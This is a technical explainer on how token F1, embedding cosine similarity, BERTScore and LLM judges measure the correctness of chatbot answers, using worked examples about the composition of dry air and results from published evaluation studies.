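Most answers in large datasets get a single human label, and some get none. Yotkova and colleagues built a benchmark of 8,827 answers for their eight classes, using a language model to help produce both the answers and the labels. People then relabelled 1,638 of the answers. Kappa between the human and original labels was 0.779. With quadratic weights, which penalise a disagreement in proportion to the square of the distance between the two classes, it was 0.879.

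The higher figure suggests that most disagreements were between classes close together in the order. That is reassuring if the labels are used to rank answers from better to worse, but less so if they are used to separate omissions from additions, because "partial" and "overinclusive-valid" are neighbours. Weighting can hide many such disagreements. If Ana and Ben's classes are ordered as correct, extraneous, incomplete, wrong, all 20 of their disagreements are between neighbours, and the weighted kappa is 0.91 instead of 0.68.

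Both of the benchmark's figures compare people with a model. The main text doesn't report how often two people chose the same class, so 0.779 is hard to interpret. If two people would agree at about the same level, the model's labels are roughly as good as a second person's, and the remaining disagreements are mostly hard cases, which clearer class definitions would help with. If two people would reach 0.95, the model is making mistakes that a careful reader would not, and these would need correcting by hand. Having a second person label a few hundred of the 1,638 answers, without seeing the existing labels, would have been enough to show which is true.

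## Why similarity scores give different errors the same number

Many projects can't afford even one human label per answer, so they rely on similarity scores instead. These scores, whether based on shared words or embeddings, reduce each comparison to one number, so very different errors can get the same score.

### Exact match and token F1

*SQuAD* (2016), a large set of questions about Wikipedia articles, defines two scores that later became standard. Both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the".

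*Exact match* is 1 if the rest of the generated answer is identical to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. *Token F1* gives partial credit for shared *tokens*, which here are words and numbers. It combines precision, the share of the generated answer's tokens that also occur in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that also occur in the generated one. The combination simplifies to

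token F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (tokens in the generated answer + tokens in the reference answer).

The order of the tokens doesn't matter. Without punctuation, the reference answer to the air question is "nitrogen about 78 and oxygen about 21", which has seven tokens. "Nitrogen and oxygen" has three tokens and shares all of them, so its score is 2 × 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.60. These are the scores of all five answers, from highest to lowest:

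| Generated answer | Category | Shared tokens | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen, about 78%, and nitrogen, about 21% | Wrong | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nitrogen, about 78%, oxygen, about 21%, and argon, about 1% | True addition | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Nitrogen, about 78%, oxygen, about 21%, and methane, about 1% | False addition | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
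| Nitrogen and oxygen | Incomplete | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| N2 at 78 percent, then O2 at 21 percent | Correct paraphrase | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

All five answers score 0 on exact match. Their token F1 scores vary, but the wrong answer scores highest because the swap changes only the word order. The correct paraphrase scores lowest because the program treats "N2" and "nitrogen" as unrelated strings. The argon and methane answers get the same score.

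Token F1 suited its original task better than it suits chatbot answers. Systems answered *SQuAD* questions by copying a short span from a passage, which kept the words in order. When two people's answers differed, they mostly differed in inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", so partial credit was sensible. Chatbots compose their own sentences, so they can use all the right words and still get the facts wrong.

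Extra reference answers help with only part of the problem. When a question has several, the program keeps the highest score, so adding a reference can never lower a score. Adding "N2 at 78% and O2 at 21%" as a second reference would raise the paraphrase's score from 0.25 to 0.75, but the swapped answer would stay at 1.00.

### Embedding similarity

Embeddings are meant to solve the problem of different words with the same meaning. The program works in four steps:

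1. An embedding model, or *encoder*, splits the generated answer into tokens and processes them together, so that neighbouring words affect how it represents each one.
2. The encoder condenses the result into one embedding, or *vector*, which has the same number of entries however long the text is. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested encoders whose vectors have between 384 and 4,096 numbers.
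3. The encoder turns the reference answer into a vector in the same way.
4. The program computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

For vectors *a* and *b*, the formula is

cosine(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖).

The top of the cosine formula multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24, the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.

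Developers usually train encoders on many pairs of texts, moving the vectors of similar texts together and those of dissimilar texts apart. The paraphrase should therefore do better than it did on token F1. But one vector has to represent topic, style, names and numbers, and this training doesn't guarantee that the detail making an answer wrong will move the vector far.

### BERTScore and cross-encoders

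Two other methods compare the texts in more detail. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) keeps a separate vector for each token. It matches each token in the reference answer to the token in the generated answer with the highest cosine, and the average of these cosines is the recall. Matching in the other direction gives the precision. The usual score is again F1, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall.

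A token's vector depends on the words around it, so "oxygen" followed by "78" has a slightly different vector from "oxygen" followed by "21". BERTScore should therefore score the swapped answer below 1, though perhaps only slightly, because every word also appears in the other text. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on pairs of sentences with scrambled words and found it more robust than the other scores they tried.

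BERTScore was designed mainly for translations and image captions. Any material missing from a translation or added to it is a fault. In question answering, some extra material is welcome, and an answer may not need everything in the reference answer.

Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, use a *cross-encoder*, a model that takes both answers joined by a separator and returns a similarity score. It can compare "N2" with "nitrogen" directly instead of condensing each into a separate vector. It is slower because it has no reference-answer vectors to compute in advance and reuse.

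One of their datasets showed the need for such a score, because 3,118 of its 3,658 model answers shared no words with the reference. Token F1 was 0 for all of these, however people had judged them. In another example, the question was how many plant species live in the Amazon region, the reference answer was "40,000", and the model answered "tens of thousands". Token F1 was 0, the cross-encoder score was 0.55, and the human rating was 0.50.

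That is an improvement, but according to *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022), neither the cross-encoder nor a version of BERTScore trained on sentence similarity did well on names. This is a serious weakness because a name is often the whole answer.

### Omissions and additions look the same

Swapping the generated answer and the reference doesn't change token F1, because the formula adds their lengths. Suppose the question asked only which two gases make up most of dry air, and the reference was "Nitrogen and oxygen". The answer "Nitrogen, about 78%, and oxygen, about 21%" would then be correct, with true additional information, and would score 0.60. "Nitrogen and oxygen" gets the same score on the original question, where it is incomplete.

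Cosine similarity is also symmetric, since *a* · *b* equals *b* · *a*. Swapping the two texts in BERTScore exchanges the precision and recall values but leaves F1 unchanged.

A cross-encoder could in principle treat the two texts differently, but it doesn't learn to from sentence-similarity ratings. The human labels that Risch and colleagues used to test their score also have a middle category that doesn't record which answer is the reference. It covers pairs in which one answer is less detailed than the other, such as "Joseph Priestley" and "Priestley". A score could therefore match those labels perfectly without separating omissions from additions.

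Reporting precision and recall separately is an easy partial remedy for token F1 and BERTScore. In the table, "Nitrogen and oxygen" has perfect precision and low recall, while the argon answer has lower precision and perfect recall. An evaluator who sees both figures can guess which answer is too short. But the argon and methane answers still get the same scores, and the swapped answer still gets perfect precision and recall.

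### One number for several faults

Even a score with a direction would have trouble with answers that have different faults, or more than one. Here are four more answers to the air question:

| Generated answer | What is wrong with it | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen, about 78%, and oxygen | Omits oxygen's share | 0.83 |
| Nitrogen, about 78%, and methane, about 1% | Omits oxygen and adds a falsehood | 0.71 |
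| Dry air is mostly nitrogen, about 78%, and oxygen, about 21%, by volume | Nothing | 0.70 |
| Nitrogen and oxygen, plus methane at about 1% | Omits both shares and adds a falsehood | 0.53 |

The answer that omits one share scores almost the same as the original methane answer, which is complete but adds a false claim. The answer with two serious faults scores slightly higher than a complete, correct sentence. Nobody could tell from a score of 0.7 what fault an answer has, or whether it has one.

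Any single score has to weight omissions against falsehoods. An evaluator who assigns points to error labels chooses the weights and can publish them, whereas the weights in token F1 depend on how many words each fault takes up. A 200-word answer that matches a 200-word reference except for one word scores 0.995, whether the model has replaced "about" with "roughly" or "safe" with "unsafe".

### Shared wording can outweigh the word that matters

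Shared topic and wording often affect embeddings more than the word that changes the meaning, although embeddings should in theory treat "roughly" and "unsafe" differently.

In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 read descriptions of two dishes and answer briefly whether each contained meat. It answered "No meat" for one and "Meat included" for the other. An embedding model gave these answers a high similarity, which Tu and colleagues attribute to the shared word "meat".

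Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, tested this more systematically. They wrote five correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine, each in different words. They then made three flawed copies of every statement, changing as little of the wording as possible:

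- one used temperatures in degrees Celsius, although the formula needs absolute temperatures;
- one swapped the hot and cold temperatures in a ratio;
- one confused the work done with the heat that the engine rejects.

The embeddings grouped each correct statement with its own three flawed copies. If they had reflected the physics, the five correct statements would have formed one group, or statements with the same flaw would have grouped together. The pattern was clearest after the researchers subtracted the average vector, which removes what all 20 statements have in common. The test covers only one embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and a small set of made-up statements. Still, the second flaw is the same kind of error as the swapped shares in the air example.

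Negation causes a similar problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity. In a more worrying example from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants who report chest tightness was changed to an instruction to administer it, and the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.9608.

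Frias attributes such results to how people write. Reversing an instruction usually means changing a word or two, while restating it faithfully can mean changing nearly every word. In his texts, the typical reversal had a word overlap with the original of about 0.72 (shared words divided by total distinct words in the pair), compared with about 0.06 for the typical full restatement. When he compared close reversals with distant restatements, every reversal scored higher than every restatement in 13 of 18 tests, which covered nine encoder set-ups and two tasks.

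That comparison exaggerates the weakness of embeddings, because the two groups differ in wording as well as meaning. Frias therefore also compared reversals and paraphrases that had the same overlap with the original. The two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons, but the encoder from a working system he audited did no better than chance. So some encoders do represent the reversal, but differences in wording can easily outweigh it. His evidence is limited to ten pairs of each type per task, one annotator and a single style of text.

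Even recent embedding models handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, while guessing would get 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56% and older types 51%. Accuracy also varied with the format of the number, averaging 62% for numbers such as 0.8 and 50% for four-digit whole numbers.

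This task is harder than comparing an answer with a reference, since the model has to represent what "over 15%" allows. Opitz and Michail tested 24 encoders on a simpler task, checking whether similarity falls as two lengths, weights, volumes or times get further apart. The encoders ordered pairs of measurements correctly 68% of the time on average, and the best one reached 75%. The errors followed the digits in the measurements. For example, two widely used encoders rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because both numbers end in ".5". Newer and larger encoders were not clearly better.

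Opitz and Michail also found that encoders often failed to match a number written in digits with the same number written in words. An evaluator who uses cosine similarity to check "about 78%" may therefore give a high score to a wrong figure that looks similar and a low score to the right figure written differently.

### The question is usually missing

Token F1, cosine similarity, BERTScore and the cross-encoder all compare the generated answer with the reference answer, normally without using the question. In the example from Bulian and colleagues, whether "secondary school" could replace "secondary school teachers" depended on the question, but token F1 is 0.80 either way.

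Pasting the question in front of both answers doesn't solve this, because it mainly adds shared words. On the air question, it would raise the paraphrase from 0.25 to 0.71 and the incomplete answer from 0.60 to 0.89. The swapped answer would still score 1.00, so the scores would only move closer together.

Tu and colleagues worked on a task in which people rate how similar two sentences are in one respect, such as the number of people or the type of room. They had a language model extract a short answer about that respect from each sentence, then trained an encoder on these answers instead of the whole sentences. The resulting scores followed the human ratings much more closely.

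An evaluator could likewise extract the part of a chatbot's reply that answers the question and compare only that part with the reference. This would stop harmless padding from lowering the score, but it would also discard false additions, so the methane answer would look perfect.

### Truth outside the reference

The argon and methane answers tie on token F1 because the reference answer can't settle which addition is true.

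Embeddings would probably give the two answers slightly different scores, but without any check of either claim. Texts about air often mention argon alongside nitrogen and oxygen, so an encoder might well place the argon answer closer to the reference. That order would be correct only by coincidence, since the same association could also favour an answer that falsely puts argon at 10%.

A mistake in the reference answer causes the opposite problem by giving a wrong answer a high score. If the reference had swapped the two gases, answer 5 would match it word for word, and all these scores would be at or near their maximum.

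### Why a fixed threshold fails

Evaluators often turn a similarity score into a verdict by picking a threshold and accepting every answer above it. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) does this with BERTScore. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building language-model applications, includes an answer grader with a default cosine similarity threshold of 0.8.

On the air question, no token F1 threshold accepts the correct paraphrase and rejects the wrong answer. A threshold of 0.9 accepts only the wrong answer. A threshold of 0.5 accepts every answer except the correct paraphrase, and one low enough to accept the paraphrase accepts every answer.

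A cosine threshold also means different things with different encoders. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six common encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, with ratings rescaled to 0–1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder. With another, the average was 0.189, which indicates that people considered those sentences barely related.

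The reason is that encoders don't use the whole range of the cosine. Each crowds its vectors into a narrow region, so even unrelated texts can get a high score, and the location of the region depends on how developers trained the encoder. Three of Tacheny's six encoders illustrate the effect:

| Encoder | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
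| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% |

People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher. A threshold of 0.8 is therefore strict with the first encoder and almost useless with the third.

Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, found similar shifts when they compared generated answers with reference answers. Their system looked up a passage and passed it to a language model, which generated the answer. With one embedding model, the average similarity was 0.88 when the system had found the right passage and 0.82 when it had found the wrong one. With another model, which they had adapted to telecoms text, the averages were 0.57 and 0.41. On average, answers based on the wrong passage scored higher with the first model than answers based on the right passage did with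 the second. A right passage doesn't guarantee a right answer, but a threshold of 0.7 would be below both averages for the first model and above both for the second.

Even with a single encoder, the useful differences may be tiny. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) compared survey replies with five statements ranging from very negative to very positive. For each reply, the highest and lowest cosines typically differed by only 0.05 to 0.10. For one reply that began "Maybe", the cosines ran from 0.812 to 0.895, so a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted all five statements as matches. The middle statement, the correct one, still had the highest cosine. Comparing a text with several alternatives can therefore work even when a single cosine means little, but evaluators with only one reference answer can't make that comparison.

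Frias tested the LlamaIndex grader on his own pairs of texts. Depending on the encoder, it accepted 42.5% to 85% of the wrong answers, and it accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. He also tested thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95 that he had found in real software. He measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good pairs accepted and the share of bad pairs rejected. Guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.525, and no combination of encoder, threshold and task exceeded 0.700.

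### What calibration can repair

*Calibration* converts raw scores to a more meaningful scale. Zhang and colleagues offer a simple version for BERTScore, whose values tend to fall in a narrow range. They average the score over a million pairs of random sentences to get a baseline *b*, then replace each score *s* with (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*), so that an unrelated pair scores about 0.

Tacheny calibrates against human ratings instead. For each encoder, he fits an increasing curve that converts a cosine into the rating people would give on average. One of the three types he tried is the S-shaped curve

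*g*(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)),

where *a* determines how steep the curve is and *b* where it rises. This works well for its purpose. After calibration, between 79% and 86% of the pairs accepted at 0.8 were ones that people had also rated at least 0.8, whichever encoder and curve he used.

The new scale depends on the ratings used to calibrate it. On two other datasets, where people had rated sentences under different instructions, the calibrated scores were too low, and for some encoders they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were. An evaluator who wants a score of 0.8 to reflect how people judge answers should therefore calibrate on human judgements of answers rather than on general ratings of sentence similarity.

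Calibration with an increasing function *g* also can't change which of two pairs scores higher. On the air question, the swapped answer still scores above the paraphrase, and the argon answer stays level with the methane answer. In Frias's audit, some faithful rewrites had a cosine as low as 0.869, while the reversed drug instruction had 0.9608. Any threshold that accepts all the faithful rewrites also accepts the reversal, with or without calibration.

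Changing the order requires information beyond the score. Frias tried adding word overlap as a second input, so that a high cosine would count for less when the two texts used the same words. He fitted the rule on one set of texts and tested it on two others. Balanced accuracy was 0.750 on one but only 0.533 on the other, which came from a different writing session and had a different relation between wording and meaning.

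Opitz and Michail tested whether the vectors contained information about physical size that cosine similarity didn't capture. They trained a model to give more weight to the positions in the vectors that best reflected size. On average, the share of measurement pairs in the right order rose only from 66.9% to 68.4%, and for some encoders it fell.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* describes retraining the encoder on sets of three sentences that a language model wrote to bring out differences in negation and hedging. Retraining can change the order of scores, but this method targets only those two differences. An encoder that handled "not" perfectly could still give a high score to an answer that swaps nitrogen and oxygen.

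## Testing a similarity score against human labels

The weaknesses of similarity scores matter more for some answers than for others. A score that handles numbers badly may still work well on questions whose answers are all names. To find out, an evaluator can have people label a sample of answers, score the same answers automatically, and compare the results:

1. Label a sample with the categories that matter for the decision. It should include answers to the same questions from at least two systems.
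2. Score every answer, and don't adjust the settings after looking at the labels.
3. List the scores separately for each category and see how far they overlap.
4. For neighbouring categories, such as true and false additions, check whether the better answer usually scores higher.
5. Only then calculate a correlation for the whole sample.

The correlation comes last because it can hide a serious failure. A score that separates perfect answers from nonsense may correlate fairly well with human labels even if it is useless for distinguishing omissions from falsehoods.

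A random sample may contain too few answers in the rare categories. A sample of 300 would contain only two to five correct answers with false additions, at the rates Yotkova and colleagues found in three models' answers. The evaluator can create more of these answers by inserting false claims into correct ones. Comparisons between categories are still useful on the altered sample, but the overall correlation no longer describes ordinary use.

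Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, compared four models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions with summaries of people's replies. The average cosine similarity was between 99.1% and 99.5% for every model, and they concluded that the models preserved the meaning in different words. But they didn't compare the scores with human judgements. They also ran a program that checks whether one text follows from or contradicts another, and it found neither for 86% to 90% of the pairs. Some encoders give even unrelated texts a high cosine, so without human labels, 99% could mean close agreement or very little. Scoring each answer against the summary for a different question would have been an easy first check.

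### Measuring whether the order is right

Three measures show how well a score follows categories that people have ranked from best to worst.

*Rank correlation* compares two orderings. For Spearman's rho, the evaluator replaces the labels and scores with their ranks, gives tied items their average rank, and calculates the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items that the two orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs, usually with an adjustment for ties.

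*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of answer pairs in which the answer with the better human label also has the higher score. It excludes pairs with equal labels. Random guessing gives 50%.

The evaluator averages the scores in each category and counts *order violations*, which are pairs of categories in which the better one doesn't have the higher average.

Here are the token F1 scores of the five answers about dry air, in the order that Yotkova and colleagues would put them:

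| Category | Token F1 |
|---|---|
| Correct paraphrase | 0.25 |
| True addition | 0.82 |
| Incomplete | 0.60 |
| False addition | 0.82 |
| Wrong | 1.00 |

Five answers make ten pairs. Token F1 orders only one pair correctly, scoring the true addition above the incomplete answer. It gives the true and false additions the same score and puts the other eight pairs in the wrong order. Pairwise accuracy is therefore 10%, and Spearman's rho is −0.82. The tie counts as an order violation, so there are nine in total. These answers were picked to expose the score's faults, so an ordinary sample would give better results.

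Counting violations alone can overrate a similarity score. If true additions average 0.70 and false ones 0.69, the order is right, but the scores may overlap so much that they are almost no help in telling whether a single answer's addition is true or false.

A good rank correlation doesn't justify a threshold either. Tacheny's six encoders all ranked sentence pairs much as people did, with a rho between 0.81 and 0.86, even though a cosine of 0.8 meant very different things from one encoder to another.

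A useful baseline for a similarity threshold is to accept every answer. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, BERTScore with a threshold of 0.5 agreed with people on 67.5% of Bing Chat's answers to one set of questions. People had judged 79.9% of those answers correct, so accepting all of them would have beaten BERTScore by 12 percentage points. Checking whether a reference answer appeared in the response gave 82.3% agreement, and a second person agreed 95.5% of the time. On the same questions, BERTScore also did worse than accepting everything for two of the other four systems.

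### Two studies from 2023

Two studies tested the usual scores against human labels when chatbots began to replace systems that gave answers of a few words. The models are old now, but the studies are still useful because they show how a score can be too low for a correct answer or too high for a wrong one.

Kamalloo and colleagues tested 12 systems on 301 questions that people had typed into Google. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had an accuracy of 12.6% when scored by exact match and 71.4% when judged by human annotators. The model had mostly given correct answers in sentences that didn't match the short reference answers.

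When the prompt included 64 sample questions with answers, InstructGPT's exact-match accuracy rose by 21 points, to 33.9%, but its accuracy as judged by people rose by only 4 points, to 75.8%. The samples evidently taught it mainly the expected format. With them, it was the best of the 12 systems according to people, but by exact match it was ahead of only InstructGPT without samples.

More flexible graders recognised many of the correct answers but also accepted wrong ones. When InstructGPT was given no examples, people judged 86 of its answers wrong, and 47 of these contained content that the annotators could not attribute to any source. InstructGPT, acting as a model judge, accepted 30 of the 47. BEM, a program trained on human ratings collected by Bulian and colleagues to judge whether answers match, accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9.

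Total accuracy can hide such mistakes because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers partly cancel out. BEM accepted about 191 of InstructGPT's answers, giving an estimated accuracy of 63.5%, only eight points below the human figure. At least 18 of those answers were wrong, so BEM must have rejected at least 42 of the 215 correct ones.

In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha and colleagues compared scores with human labels for 1,200 answers, 80% of them correct:

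| Score | Average for correct answers | Average for incorrect answers | Spearman's rho with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Token F1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Token recall | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

Wrong answers rarely got a high token F1 score, but half of the correct answers scored 0.33 or less. A threshold of 0.5 would have accepted only 39% of the correct answers.

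Token recall did almost as well as GPT-4 and better than BERTScore F1, which had a rho of only 0.32. One question asked at which theatre the composer of the musical *Big Fish* is a resident artist. The reference answer was "Ars Nova Theater", and the model gave that name in a sentence that also named the composer and New York City. Token recall is 1 because the sentence contains all three words of the reference, but token F1 is only 0.26 because it also contains 17 other words.

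Recall suited these labels because it doesn't penalise additions, and the annotators judged only the part of each response that answered the question. If the sentence had put the theatre in Chicago, recall would still be 1. Recall would have matched the labels less well if the annotators had marked down false additions.

The choice of score also affected which system scored higher. On one dataset, FiD, a system trained specifically for the task, scored 53.9 on token F1, compared with 16.2 for GPT-3.5. On recall, GPT-3.5 scored higher, with 58.0 to FiD's 54.5.

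The correlations in this study are not all on the same scale. If a share *p* of the answers is correct and a score has no ties, the highest rho it can reach with yes-or-no labels is

√(3*p*(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is 0.80, so the maximum is about 0.69, even for a score that ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. GPT-4 gave yes-or-no verdicts, which can match the labels exactly, so its maximum was 1.

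Pairwise accuracy gives a fairer comparison of BERTScore and GPT-4. For a score without ties, it equals (1 + rho/rho_max)/2, where rho_max is the maximum possible rho. BERTScore's rho of 0.32 therefore corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 73%. GPT-4's is about 88%, counting ties as half right. BERTScore is still clearly worse, but the rho values of 0.32 and 0.67 make the gap look larger than it is.

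### Baseline results on the eight-class benchmark

Labels that only separate correct from incorrect answers can't show whether a score distinguishes omissions from additions. Yotkova and colleagues tested this on 7,827 answers, spread almost evenly over their eight classes. Their baselines were BERTScore and four other scores:

- *BLEU* counts the word sequences that two texts share;
- *ROUGE-L* uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order;
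- *METEOR* also matches different forms of a word and synonyms;
- *COMET* is a model trained on human ratings of translations.

Eight classes make 28 pairs, but the top three classes rank equally, which leaves 25 pairs with a right order. The last three columns give pairwise accuracy on neighbouring classes that are hard to separate:

| Score | Pairwise accuracy | Class pairs reversed, of 25 | Paraphrase above incomplete | True addition above incomplete | True addition above false addition |
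|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52% | 14 | 36% | 51% | 35% |
| ROUGE-L | 55% | 12 | 23% | 27% | 28% |
| METEOR | 54% | 12 | 41% | 71% | 36% |
| BERTScore | 56% | 11 | 52% | 32% | 31% |
| COMET | 61% | 9 | 47% | 27% | 42% |

BERTScore's overall accuracy was 56%, barely better than guessing, and its average scores put 11 of the 25 class pairs in the wrong order. The sample is large enough that chance explains little of this poor performance. BERTScore's rho was 0.16, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.18.

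In the last column, BERTScore gave the true addition a higher score than the false one in only 31% of pairs. A score that couldn't tell them apart would be right about half the time, so the two sets of answers must have differed in some other way. Length is a plausible explanation. If the true additions were longer, any score that penalises extra words would rate them lower, true or not. Reversing the score would therefore not make it a detector of false additions. An evaluator who gets a result far below 50% should first compare the lengths of the answers.

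The low figures for paraphrases have a clearer cause. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, wrote the answers to fit each class. It was told to reproduce part of the reference for an incomplete answer and to use different wording for a paraphrase, so scores that count shared words favour the incomplete answers.

The result for true additions and incomplete answers depends on which of the two classes the evaluator ranks higher. If the evaluator reversed that order, BERTScore would be right in 68% of pairs instead of 32%, and METEOR in 29% instead of 71%.

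The benchmark has other limits. Its omissions and false additions were written for the test, and real ones may look different. The questions come from school and undergraduate multiple-choice tests and have short answers, so they provide little evidence of how the scores would handle a long explanation. A pair can also consist of answers to two different questions, which adds noise because some questions lead to higher scores than others. The baselines include neither the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings nor a model judge, so the 56% does not apply to either method.

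### Tests with sentence embeddings

A study of questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, fills part of that gap. Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues (2026), in *VākQA*, took 100 questions from quiz videos and collected answers from four models. Five native speakers rated the 400 answers from 1 to 5. These are the rank correlations with the average human rating:

| Method | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
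| BLASER-2.0, a sentence-embedding score | 0.36 |
| Exact match | 0.37 |
| Token F1 | 0.49 |
| Gemini as judge | 0.86 |

The embedding score did no better than exact match. In one example, the question was which parts of India cyclones often hit. The reference answer was the east coast, and the model listed four states on that coast. Akkiraju and colleagues consider the model's answer correct and more detailed than the reference, but its token F1 was 0 and its BLASER-2.0 score was only 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 5.

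The judge's 0.86 may be somewhat too high. Akkiraju and colleagues revised its prompt repeatedly to raise the correlation with human ratings. If they used the same 400 answers for the revisions and the final test, the prompt may fit those answers better than it would fit new ones. The usual remedy is to set aside some labelled answers for testing after the prompt is final.

The study also shows why evaluators should check whether scores are too high or too low overall, as well as whether they rank answers the way people do. Two versions of Google's Gemma model, used as judges, correlated almost equally with human ratings, at 0.81 and 0.80. But on average, one rated answers 0.34 points higher than people did, while the other rated them 0.07 points lower. Correlation doesn't measure that difference, which would affect any threshold or published average.

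Cosine similarity did better in *SEFORA* (2026), although the texts were comments on student essays, not answers to questions. Scores from small encoders and BERTScore correlated with annotators' similarity ratings at below 0.3. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reached 0.67, but only with a particular phrase about instructor feedback in front of each comment. Because the result depended on the encoder and the added phrase, a good result with one set-up is not evidence that another will work.

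### Ranking systems and grading single answers

A score can put systems in the right order and still grade many single answers wrongly, because errors partly cancel out in an average. Suppose a score accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. System A gets 70% of its answers right and system B gets 50% right:

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Answers misgraded |
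|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 56% | 12% | 68% | 26% |
| System B | 40% | 20% | 60% | 30% |

The score correctly puts A ahead, although it misgrades more than a quarter of all answers.

Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025), in *CUS-QA*, measured both abilities. They collected questions about local facts from Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, and had two people judge each model's answers. The table shows how well several methods ranked the models by average quality and how well they graded single answers to text questions. The scores include chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters, and BLEURT, a model that predicts human ratings of a text:

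| Method | Ranking systems | Grading single answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| chrF | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| BLEURT | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 as judge | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The columns use different kinds of correlation, so the drop between them is only approximate. The correlations in the first column are also uncertain because the study ranked only a handful of text models. With five systems, swapping two adjacent ranks lowers rho from 1 to 0.9. One model was far ahead of the rest, often by 15 to 20 percentage points, which made it easy to rank first.

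Libovický and colleagues attribute the good results for chrF and similar scores to the many names among the answers. A name usually has few acceptable forms, so matching letters or words is a reasonable test. The results were less stable for questions about pictures, where chrF's correlation for ranking systems fell to 0.55. BERTScore's was −0.27, meaning that it tended to rank worse systems higher.

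*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reported the same problem earlier in machine translation. Leading scores correlated with human judgments at up to 0.9 across a large group of systems, but they were reliable only for coarse distinctions between good and poor translations. Developers more often need to compare two systems of similar quality, and a high correlation across many systems is little evidence that a score can reliably rank them.

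Errors cancel out only if the score makes them at the same rate for each system. If system B in the example writes long, confident answers and the score accepts 60% of its wrong ones, B's total rises to 70% and it overtakes A. Similarly, in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, BEM ranked most of the 12 systems much as people did, but it put InstructGPT without sample answers ahead of InstructGPT with them, while people ranked those two the other way round. Across all 12 systems, Kendall's tau with the human ranking was 0.70 for BEM, compared with 0.37 for token F1 and 0.23 for exact match.

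The test should therefore match how the score will be used. Someone choosing between two models can check whether the score ranks systems correctly, provided the systems in the test write in styles similar to those of the two models. Someone flagging bad answers for review needs to know how accurate the score is for individual answers.

### When a score tracks the difficulty of the question

Even a high correlation across individual answers can be misleading. Brabant compared automatic scores with human ratings of 96 answers, all from one system. To warn readers about the results, Brabant imagines a score that measures only how easy a question is. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so this score would correlate with human ratings. But it would be useless for comparing systems, because every system would get the same score.

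Here is a small example with two systems, A and B:

| | Human rating of A | Human rating of B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 5 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Medium question | 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hard question | 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The correlation between the ratings and the scores is 0.93 across all six answers. But people rated A higher on every question, and the scores never show this difference.

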